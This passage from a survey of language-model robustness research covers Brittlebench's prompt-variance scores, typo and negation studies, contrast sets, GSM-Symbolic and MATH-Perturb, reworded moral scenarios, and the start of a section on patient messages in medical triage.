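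The prompt part made up roughly half of the variance on most of the open models and more than a quarter on the two commercial ones, whose total variance was smaller. A model can have a high brittleness score with few unstable answers. If a model always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets the other two right under half the prompts, its accuracy is 99%, its total variance is 0.0099 and its prompt part is 0.005, so its brittleness score is 51%. A weaker model might always get 50 right, always get 40 wrong and get the other ten right under half the prompts. It has five times as many unstable answers, but its score is only 0.025 / 0.2475, or 10%. With no consistent errors, the accurate model has so little total variance that two unstable answers account for half of it.

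A very weak model can also score high. If it guesses at random on every question, each p_d is about the same and nearly all the variance falls in the prompt part. More than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA came from the prompt part, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have become so good at these tests that they now differ mainly in robustness. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is hard enough that guessing by the smaller models could produce the same result.

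The score also includes some randomness between runs of the same prompt, which the full derivation represents with a third term. Romanou and colleagues assume this term is close to zero because they used nearly deterministic settings, but they ran each prompt only once and couldn't check. They therefore call the part they attribute to the prompt an upper bound.

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the missing term can be. The study scored the same clean questions twice on five open models. Although the models always chose the most probable token, 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong, because of small numerical differences in how the software processes batches of text. If a model answers an item correctly with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p) and two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so a flip rate of 7.5%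 implies an average variance of 0.0375. For a model with 60% accuracy, whose total variance is 0.24, this alone would produce a brittleness score of about 16%. Brittlebench used different software and models, so this figure can't be subtracted directly from its scores.

### Losses by family

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost on the six multiple-choice benchmarks when the prompt contained no worked examples. Each figure is for the most harmful edit in its family.

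| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
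| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

Reporting only the worst edit makes the losses look larger than they would be for a typical edit. It also puts the word-level family at a disadvantage, since six edits have more chances to produce a bad result than three. The average loss over the six word-level edits was 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. Claude's worst result came from runs of extra spaces, which lowered its score more than typos did (4.28 points). Spaces around punctuation lowered it by only 0.19.

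Apart from typos and dropped words, every edit outside the padding family lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 3.55 to 5.66 points. This included spaces around punctuation, which hardly affected Claude or Qwen3-32B. Padding changed GPT-5's accuracy by less than one point. It would be surprising if a persona, a split word and a paraphrase all did about the same damage, so something else these runs had in common may have lowered the scores. A second run on the clean questions would have helped to settle this. The loss from paraphrasing is also very uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, they got a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points.

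Paraphrasing the questions hurt the other models' results only slightly and improved those of two Llama models. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and about 98% of the annotators' ratings of them were 4 or 5 out of 5. Rewording can do much more harm. When Hu and colleagues had a small Qwen model compress questions, as some dictation tools do, average accuracy fell by 24.1% of its original value. It still fell by 14.9% when they counted only the questions whose meaning an LLM judge rated as unchanged.

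The large losses from padding are harder to explain as misunderstanding, because the question stays the same. When the prompt also contained worked examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7% with quotation marks at each end, far below random guessing. The model probably failed to put a letter in the required tag in many of its replies, which the software would count as wrong. This would be a fault for a company whose program reads the tag, but it is weak evidence of whether the model knew the answer, as in the scoring dispute over templates. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports a similar problem. Errors in the prompt often left the translation as good as before but made the model worse at following instructions, so software had trouble finding the translation in the reply.

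The same question applies to the mathematics results. Padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score on GSM8K from 65.1% to 20.5%, while added context raised Llama-3.3-70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%. Both clean scores are suspiciously low. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 92% and 95% for the same Llama model on samples of 100 clean GSM8K problems. If Brittlebench's setup was missing a large share of correct answers on the unedited questions, an edit could raise or lower the score just by changing how the model lays out its reply.

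On HumanEval, word-level edits lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen3-32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the errors into their programs, for instance by writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number", and a program with a space inside a name won't run. HumanEval's prompts contain the opening lines of the program, so splitting their words damages code as well as English. The drop is therefore weak evidence that models misunderstand a badly typed request. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the most harmful typing error lowered the score on the same benchmark by only 2.5 points.

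### Whether the questions kept their meaning

Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving if the question still contains everything a reader needs to answer it. They checked the four riskiest edits: typos, dropped words, merged words and split words. Three experts compared 35 questions with their edited versions for each combination of edit and benchmark. GPT-5 then judged 100 pairs per combination, 2,400 in all. It found only five in which the edit had removed something essential, a preservation rate of 99.8%. The failures involved words with a precise logical or scientific role, such as a broken "greater than" or a missing "of" between two quantities.

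The human experts seem to have judged the questions less favourably than GPT-5 did. They agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of cases. If this refers to the yes-or-no judgement, and GPT-5 almost never said that the meaning had changed, then most of the other 6% must be questions that the experts rejected and GPT-5 accepted. By the experts' judgement, the meaning would then be preserved in closer to 94% of questions, which is still high. However, the experts and GPT-5 saw the original beside each altered question, which makes a garbled word easy to recognise. The model under test gets only the garbled version.

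Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much lower rates from a similar comparison in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, which added typos to 45 prompts. Two members of the team rated each result and a third settled disagreements. A prompt passed only if it kept both its meaning and the key information for the task. The pass rate was 88.3% at a typo rate of 0.1, 76.7% at 0.4 and 63.3% at 0.7. The sample was small and included open-ended tasks, where one damaged word in an instruction can matter more than in a multiple-choice question. Still, the gap between 88% and 99.8% is large enough that the exact wording of the check probably matters as much as the typos.

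Brittlebench's default settings produce far more typos than most people make. Each word has a 50% chance of receiving typos, and the setting for each character is also 50%. If the software applies both settings independently, a twelve-word question has about six damaged words, and a damaged word of eight letters has about four wrong letters. Qwen3-32B lost only 7.5 points under these conditions, which could reasonably count as evidence of robustness.

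Hu and colleagues measured how accuracy changes as typos increase. It barely changed until about 12% of the words contained an error, and then fell quickly. When every word contained an error, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 30 to 40 points in the worst cases. Putting three errors in each of 20% of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as putting one error in each of 50%, because a reader can often guess a word with one wrong letter but not one with three. Brittlebench's default setting puts several errors in each of many words, so its typo result falls in the range where accuracy drops quickly. Romanou and colleagues also varied the amount of noise, on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. Adding more typos lowered accuracy almost throughout, while adding more spaces or line breaks at the ends had irregular and mostly small effects.

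The kind of typo also affects how well models cope. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built MulTypo, a generator that imitates human typing errors. It replaces letters with neighbouring keys, swaps letters typed by different hands, and makes more errors in long words. On average, English readers judged 10.0 out of 15 of its sentences natural, compared with 4.8 for typos that ignored the keyboard layout. Language models also handled the realistic errors better, perhaps because they had seen similar ones in training. Hu and colleagues found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Substituting neighbouring keys lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, and substituting random letters lowered it by 3.6.

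Even these errors come from software. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues collected mistakes that people made while writing to a chatbot, and Liu and colleagues say that their typos don't represent natural writing. A test on real messages would also have to account for missing context, which often accompanies careless typing and could lower the quality of an answer by itself.

### Rankings that change

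Many people use benchmarks mainly to decide which model is better. For each multiple-choice benchmark, Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on the clean questions and again after each edit. The ranking changed in 63% of cases. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average rank correlation with the clean ranking was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for line breaks at the ends. Swapping two neighbours among six models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94, so the line breaks often changed the order substantially.

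The 63% figure counts any change at all, including a swap between two models with almost equal scores. Such swaps can happen when nobody has edited anything. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found a rule of thumb for the standard error of the difference between two models' scores:

$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{N}}$$

For two models with 75% accuracy on 1,000 questions, this error is about 1.4 points. Wang also found that variation between runs usually contributes more to it than the choice of questions. In Brittlebench, the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters are only 1.7 points apart on average, so they could easily change places on some benchmarks in a second run of the clean questions. Romanou and colleagues didn't report how often that happens, so the 63% can't be attributed entirely to the edits. The low correlations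 for padding probably do reflect a real effect.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) provides better evidence that some models are much more sensitive to typos than others of similar ability. It tested 41 open models on requests like those people give to a voice assistant. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's. The comparison used one random set of typos on 500 requests, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Changing everything to lower case had no effect on any competitive model, possibly only because the requests were already in lower case.

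### Two edits at once

Real messages often contain several kinds of noise. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B's performance dropped by up to about 45%, far more than with any single edit. The order of the edits also mattered, as it does in *perturber*, and the two edits rarely cancelled each other out. These results come from one model on one benchmark, and Qwen3-8B was unusually sensitive to quotation marks at the ends of a prompt.

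Like Gui and colleagues with TextFlint, Liu and colleagues compared the combined loss with the sum of the separate losses. One of their edits rewrote prompts in the style of a learner of English, using rules based on eight first languages, and the other added typos. If Δ is the loss from clean text, their interaction score is

$$\delta=(\Delta_{\text{style}}+\Delta_{\text{typo}})-\Delta_{\text{both}}$$

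A positive δ means that the two edits together lower the score by less than the sum of their separate losses, and a negative δ means that they lower it by more. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 96.8% of clean GSM8K problems, 71.7% with the style based on Arabic, 91.0% with heavy typos and 64.6% with both. The separate losses of 25.1 and 5.8 points add up to 30.9, and the combined loss is 32.2, so δ is −1.3 points and the two effects are nearly additive.

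This was the usual pattern. Across all four models and all styles, the average δ on GSM8K was 0.1 points. On MMLU, the combined loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses, mainly because of Llama-3-8B. Some overlap is unavoidable, since two perturbations can make a model miss the same question, which counts only once in the combined loss. On two open-ended tests scored by an LLM judge, the combined loss was slightly larger than the sum on average, but results differed between models. The paper on translation prompts likewise found that combining natural errors compounds their effects.

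Like any large effect, the 25-point loss for the Arabic style calls for caution, because some of it may come from faulty edits. When the team checked the style edits by hand, only 60% to 73% of the prompts, depending on the style, had kept their meaning and key information. If a rewritten mathematics problem leaves out a needed quantity, no model can work out the right answer.

### Whether reasoning protects a model

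Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This might help with noisy text, because the model could restate the question correctly and work from the corrected version. Romanou and colleagues tested this idea on Claude Opus 4.5, using typos, dropped words and extra spaces.

| | Clean | Edited | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain-of-thought | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
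| With chain-of-thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Reasoning made the loss in accuracy 0.41 points smaller, a reduction of about 15%. (The paper gives 17%, which comes from dividing by the smaller loss.) The difference is statistically significant because there are so many questions, but it is tiny, and it depends on measuring the loss in points of accuracy. Without chain-of-thought, the edits raised the error rate from 8.00% to 10.79%, an increase of 35%. With it, the error rate rose from 6.98% to 9.36%, an increase of 34%. By this measure, reasoning made Claude more accurate but barely more robust to noise.

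These figures exclude questions from which the software could not extract an answer, so they don't show whether chain-of-thought prevents formatting failures. Preventing those failures may matter more in practice than the 0.41 points.

Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when the noise leaves the reasoning intact. They had GPT-5 rate each piece of reasoning from 0 to 100, and the noise lowered the average rating by about two points. Higher ratings were associated with correct answers, but this link is less informative because GPT-5's prompt included the correct answer. GPT-5 had instructions to ignore whether the model was right, but it could still detect when the reasoning favoured a different option.

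Two other studies reached opposite conclusions about whether built-in reasoning helps models handle typing errors. Hu and colleagues found that giving a model a budget of thinking tokens recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to typing errors. It did not help with questions rewritten in a spoken style, and it worsened results on compressed questions. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on four tasks, replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key in 10% of the words. The model's average accuracy fell by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 points with reasoning on high. When they swapped adjacent letters instead, the losses were 5.0 and 8.7 points.

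Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies treated numbers. Hu and colleagues protected all numbers from their edits, as Zhao and colleagues did in MulTypo, but Zhu and colleagues didn't. When Zhu and colleagues tested four open models on GSM8K problems, swaps that changed a number turned a correct answer into a wrong one 77% of the time, compared with 33% when the numbers stayed intact. But a swap that changes 48 to 84 also changes the correct answer, so a model that reasons perfectly about the new number is wrongly counted as failing. Thinking for longer can't recover the original number, because the prompt no longer contains it.

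Changes to numbers in the questions can't explain all of the GPT-5.4 results. Neighbouring-key errors also lowered its score on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a text, by 23 points with reasoning on and 6 points with reasoning off. Each figure comes from only 100 questions, so the comparison is suggestive at best. GPT-5.4 is the newest commercial model in any of these experiments, but it is well behind the best models of late 2026. A more convincing test would give a current model several hundred questions, leave the numbers unchanged, and run each version more than once with reasoning on and off.

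## Negation and other edits that should change the answer

All of Brittlebench's edits leave the correct answer unchanged, but a test for over-stability needs a small edit that makes the original answer wrong. In 2020, systems often failed such tests when the edit was a negation. Current models still fail many of them, although some of the test questions are ambiguous.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts, mostly the people who had built the dataset, edit test items by hand, usually so that the correct label changed. One item says that an astronaut followed a normal career path "once she was picked" by NASA. The model has to identify the order of the two events, and changing "once" to "before" reverses it.

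An original item x and its edited versions form a contrast set. The edited versions are a sample from

$$\{(x',y') : d(x,x')<\varepsilon\},\qquad \text{usually with } y'\neq y$$

where y is the correct label and d measures how far apart two texts are. In practice the experts judged the distance themselves. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every item right, including the original.

The aim was to catch shortcuts that raise scores on ordinary held-out items. In SNLI, a collection of inference problems, the word "cat" almost never appears when the second sentence follows from the first, so a model that sees "cat" can rule out that relationship without understanding either sentence. Gardner and colleagues tested strong models of the time on ten datasets, including these four. The figures are percentages, and the scoring measure differs between tasks.

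| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching a phrase to the right word | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last row shows why consistency is worth measuring. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". If the two accuracy figures cover the same sentences, the parser got exactly one sentence right in about 76% of pairs (64.7 + 46.0 − 2 × 17.3), which is also what happens when a parser ignores the edit.

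The edited items were not much harder for people. Team members who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones. On a task about pronouns, however, their score fell by 6.8 points, so the model's 15-point loss on that task may be partly because the edited items were harder.

Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 would take about 17 to 50 hours. This work is hard to automate. A program that adds typos can reuse the old label, but an edit that changes the answer needs a new one. As Gardner and colleagues point out, producing that label usually requires a model that can already do the task.

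### Questions with "not" in them

When testers negate a question, they don't have to work out a new correct answer. If the answer to "What is the capital of Spain?" is Madrid, any other city is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", so the tester only needs to know that Madrid is now wrong.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, from October 2026, applies this idea to questions about facts, invented worlds and pictures. Software inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question. GPT-5.6 Luna then checked the resulting 126,756 pairs of original and negated questions and rejected 17% of them, many because "never" had added a reference to time. This left 105,048 pairs, about half of them for the final test.

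The study kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation, and measured how often adding the negation changed the answer. It then measured how many of the changed answers were still the right kind of thing, such as a city when the question asked for one. The table gives averages in percent.

| Model | Weights | Original questions right | Answer changed | Changed answers of the right kind |
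|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | closed | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | closed | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | open | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | open | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | open | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | open | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | open | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |

Models changed their answers 28.9% to 62.6% of the time and gave the right kind of answer 87.2% to 97.8% of the time. Open models had both the lowest and the highest rates on each measure, with the two closed models in between. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer slightly more than half the time. When models did change their answers, the new answers were rarely absurd.

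GPT-5.6 Luna also judged the answers. Its verdicts on repetition matched those of most human annotators in 98% of the cases they checked, but all of those answers came from Gemma 3 12B. A more serious concern is that some of the repetitions could be guesses about what the user meant. Few people ever ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a person who read that question might take the "not" for a mistake and reply "Madrid".

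### Why a model repeats the answer

The study found that the more probability the six open models had given to their original answer, such as Madrid, the more often they repeated it when the prompt was negated. The strength of this link varied between models.

Models also tend to give one answer more often than others to negated questions of a given type. For example, if a model usually says "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of a given country, it will usually be right for Spain and wrong for France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, negating a question changed the answer less often when the original answer was also the model's most common answer to negated questions of that type.

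To find the cause, the researchers looked inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They describe three changes that follow when "not" enters the question:

- Some attention heads look less at the words that lead to the original answer, such as "Spain".
- Other heads support the whole category, in this case cities.
- Neurons in the later layers raise the probability of a few favoured candidates, such as "Paris".

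On this account, the model weakens one answer and strengthens another, without using stored information about Madrid to determine what to exclude. It fails if the first answer is still stronger. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated itself.

Interventions on the failed cases give partial support. Doubling the change in 256 selected neurons cut repetition from 100% to 58.6%. Removing what the selected heads still drew from words like "Spain" cut it only to 94.9%, so other parts of the model must have been supplying the original answer too. The evidence is weaker outside the Gemma family. Subtracting the average effect of negation from the model's internal state returned Gemma 3 12B to its original answer in 41.8% of cases, up from 4.6% without the intervention. At the same layer, this raised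 the rate only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B and barely changed it in Llama 3.1 8B.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) gives a different explanation. In its experiments, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had a working mechanism for negation, along with "shortcut" heads that promote words associated with the negated concept. After "not an amphibian", for example, these heads may still make "frog" more likely. The two explanations are compatible, since a shortcut can more easily override a weak correction.

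The October study also trained Gemma 3 12B to make a larger correction when it was more confident. On five sources not used in training, the answer-change rate rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, with almost no loss on the original questions. Two standard training methods achieved higher rates, but more than 40% of their changed answers were the wrong type of answer. Ordinary fine-tuning kept the right type but made the model rely on a few stock replies. A developer who measured only the answer-change rate would have preferred one of these worse methods.

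### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The wording of a negation can matter more than its presence. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models in July 2026 on short inferences with words like "probably" and "must". In one prompt, Savir must be at the party, and the question is whether it is correct that Savir will probably be there. The answer is yes, but it should change to no if "correct" is replaced with "incorrect" or "not correct".

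Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 52.3% when the negation was a prefix, as in "incorrect" and "invalid", and 33.6% with "not correct" and "not valid". Guessing would give 50%. A model with perfect accuracy would answer "yes" to about 27% of these questions.

| Model | Accuracy, prefix | Accuracy, "not" | "Yes" replies, prefix | "Yes" replies, "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5 | 37.2 | 18.1 | 56.5 |
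| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7 | 59.1 | 31.1 | 17.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy of 17.5% on yes-or-no questions is far below chance, which means it gave the opposite of the expected answer fairly consistently. The likely reason, which Hasan and colleagues discuss, is that "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" can be a rhetorical question that invites agreement. On that reading, the right answer is yes and Sonnet's accuracy is about 82.5%, so many of these failures are arguably false positives. Developers still have good reason to avoid "Is it not correct that" in their own prompts because it is ambiguous.

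The rhetorical reading doesn't fully explain the results. "Is it not probable that...?" can also be rhetorical, but accuracy was 56.5% on that form and 29.2% on "Does it not follow that...?" These figures are for quick answers, since Hasan and colleagues turned off written reasoning wherever a model allowed it.

They also looked for models that prefer one answer whatever the question. Let V and I stand for accuracy on valid and invalid inferences, with a plus for ordinary questions and a minus for negated ones. "Yes" is correct for V⁺ and I⁻, and "no" for V⁻ and I⁺. Their main score is the worse of the two averages:

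$$\text{floor}=\min\left(\frac{V^{+}+I^{-}}{2},\ \frac{V^{-}+I^{+}}{2}\right)$$

For Claude Opus 4.7 the averages are 0.570 and 0.816, so its floor is 0.570. The smallest Qwen3 model nearly always answered "yes", which gave it an overall accuracy of 54.8% but a floor of 0.095. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675.

### Edited mathematics problems

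When an edit changes a math problem, software can compute the new answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school problems from GSM8K into templates whose names and numbers can vary. If a girl buys x boxes of y pens and gives away z, for example, the software can calculate xy − z and require z to be smaller than xy. The researchers produced 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models.

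The models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some models had seen the originals in training, and hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment on 20 of the open models. With only 100 originals, a model that gets 85 of them right has a standard error of up to 3.6 points, so a small drop may be chance. They also noticed that the new versions tend to contain larger numbers. To separate the two effects, they fitted this model to each system's results:

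$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=\beta_0+\beta_1 V+\beta_2\gamma+u_t$$

V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and u_t is the difficulty of template t. The term γ adds up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, so a problem containing 12 and 300 has γ ≈ 1.08 + 2.48 = 3.56. (The researchers centred γ on its average before fitting.)

Without the γ term, only eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop. With it, four of those eight drops were no longer significant. One small model, phi-2, had no significant drop when it could write a Python program to do the arithmetic. These results undermine the broad claim about reasoning, but they don't prove that the other twelve models were unaffected, because 100 templates may be too few to detect a small drop.

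Changing the numbers in a math problem doesn't change how to solve it. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wanted edits that make the original method fail, which a template can't easily provide. Twelve doctoral students took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and wrote two versions of each. The simple version has a new answer but uses the same method, while the hard version looks almost as similar to the original but needs a different, harder method. A second annotator checked every answer.

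One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting together. There are 120 possible groups, and 10 of them consist of three people in adjacent seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a random order, and the second speaker has to sit next to both the first and the third. Of the 720 possible orders, 20 qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In about three of its ten failures, it reduced the problem to the original one and answered 1/12.

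| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions. The annotators made these problems more difficult on purpose, so the drop alone is not evidence of over-stability. A set of unfamiliar problems of equal difficulty would have shown how much of the drop came from the resemblance to a known problem.

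These models are all old, and there seem to be no published MATH-Perturb scores for the models of late 2026. The unedited problems have become too easy to distinguish between good models. On Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a related set, Gemini 3 Pro was already at 96.4% in January. The newest models also do well on much harder questions. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 91 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85 on 100 mathematics questions, 41 of which no model had solved in the first stage of testing. These scores make a general inability to reason very implausible, but they don't measure how the models do on edited problems.

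The closest recent evidence comes mostly from edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven families of edits to the 100 original problems from GSM-Symbolic. Only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when irrelevant context was added, and the stronger models handled most changes of format and wording. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the form of competition problems. Performance fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6.

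The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes edits that change the answer, such as expert edits that make olympiad problems unsolvable. On one problem, expert edits lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 70% to 20%. On another, rephrasing alone lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 100% to 60%. The organisers picked these cases to show that their edits can disrupt a model, so the cases are little evidence of how often such disruption occurs.

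### Reworded moral scenarios

Moral judgements have no computable answer, so the tester has to ask people. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short scenarios from earlier research and changed a word or two, sometimes a single letter. They analysed ratings from 374 Americans, who each saw either the original or the reworded set. Ratings ran from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated the same scenarios ten times each.

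| Edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to **shame** → **shave** him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaign to free **wrongfully** → **rightfully** convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Found a briefcase and looked for its **owner** → **key** | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Set traps to kill **stray cats** → **rats** | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
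| Helped a man in a wheelchair **across** → **into** a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

The correlation between human and model ratings was at least 0.97 on the original scenarios but fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones, mainly because people changed their ratings more than the models did. Average human ratings moved by 2.20 points per scenario, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for CENTAUR, a version of Llama trained on millions of human responses from psychology experiments.

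The fall in correlation exaggerates the problem. Every original scenario had a human average almost two points or more from zero, so a model's ratings would have correlated almost perfectly with people's even if it could only tell good acts from bad ones. Many reworded scenarios fall near the middle of the scale, where that ability is not enough. The sizes of the shifts are better evidence, although human ratings are also imperfect. On average, people rated helping a man in a wheelchair into traffic positively, but their ratings varied widely, so some of them probably missed the edit too. All four models are old, and current ones may detect far more of these changes.

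### Whether models remember the originals

Schröder and colleagues suggest that the models do well on the original scenarios because the same or similar text was in their training data. This would explain why "shave him" gets almost the same rating as "shame him". But a model that gives too little weight to single words would behave the same way on a scenario it had never seen.

The mathematics results are clearer. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training half but only 5.2% of those from its test half. After a simple edit, it solved between 7% and 8% of both, so most of its success on the training half depended on the exact problems. The stronger models show no such pattern. On the hard versions, o1-mini scored 79.3% on problems from the training half and 77.4% on those from the test half, though both halves are public and it may have seen either.

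Huang and colleagues describe a subtler fault in those stronger models, in which a model applies a memorised method without checking whether it still fits. They read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% to this kind of memorisation, compared with 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With so few cases, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 60%. They also found that putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt could mislead a model on the hard version, so a familiar-looking example can do harm even when the model has no need to remember it. In the GSM-Symbolic data, Długosz and colleagues found only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, for which learned patterns were the best remaining explanation.

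Memorised questions can't be the main cause of the negation failures. One of the six sources, PhantomWiki, generates fictional people and family trees, and the researchers made 20 new worlds for the study, so no model could have memorised the answers. When the researchers negated these questions, for example by asking who is not Vita Herrera's father-in-law, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 39.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for questions about real facts. For Claude Sonnet 5, the two rates were almost the same, at 67.0% and 66.3%.

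## Patient messages: how tone, typos and gender cues change medical advice

Patients describe the same complaint in very different ways, and a chatbot's medical advice should depend on the complaint, not the wording. This has mattered more since 7 January 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that the service's mistakes can reach patients without a clinician checking them first.

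In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patients' messages to imitate people whom a language model might serve badly. CheckList's fairness tests also swapped identity words, but here the model's output is a decision about care.

### Nine edits and the patients they stand for

| Edit | What it does | Patients it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | "she" becomes "he", "husband" becomes "wife" | women |
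| Gender removed | "she" becomes "they" | non-binary people and others who use neutral pronouns |
| Uncertain language | adds "maybe", "I think" | people with health anxiety |
| Colourful language | adds "wow", "really" | people with a dramatic manner |
| Typos, extra white space, exclamation marks, all capitals, all lower case | changes characters by a fixed rule | people with limited English or little skill with technology |

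The team chose the two tone edits because earlier research had linked a patient's uncertainty or emotion to differences in care, and because both readers and software associate such language with women. The character edits also imitate faults in the software that transmits the message. The typos changed or added a letter at 3% of positions, which damaged about one word in eight, a much smaller share than in Brittlebench's exam questions.

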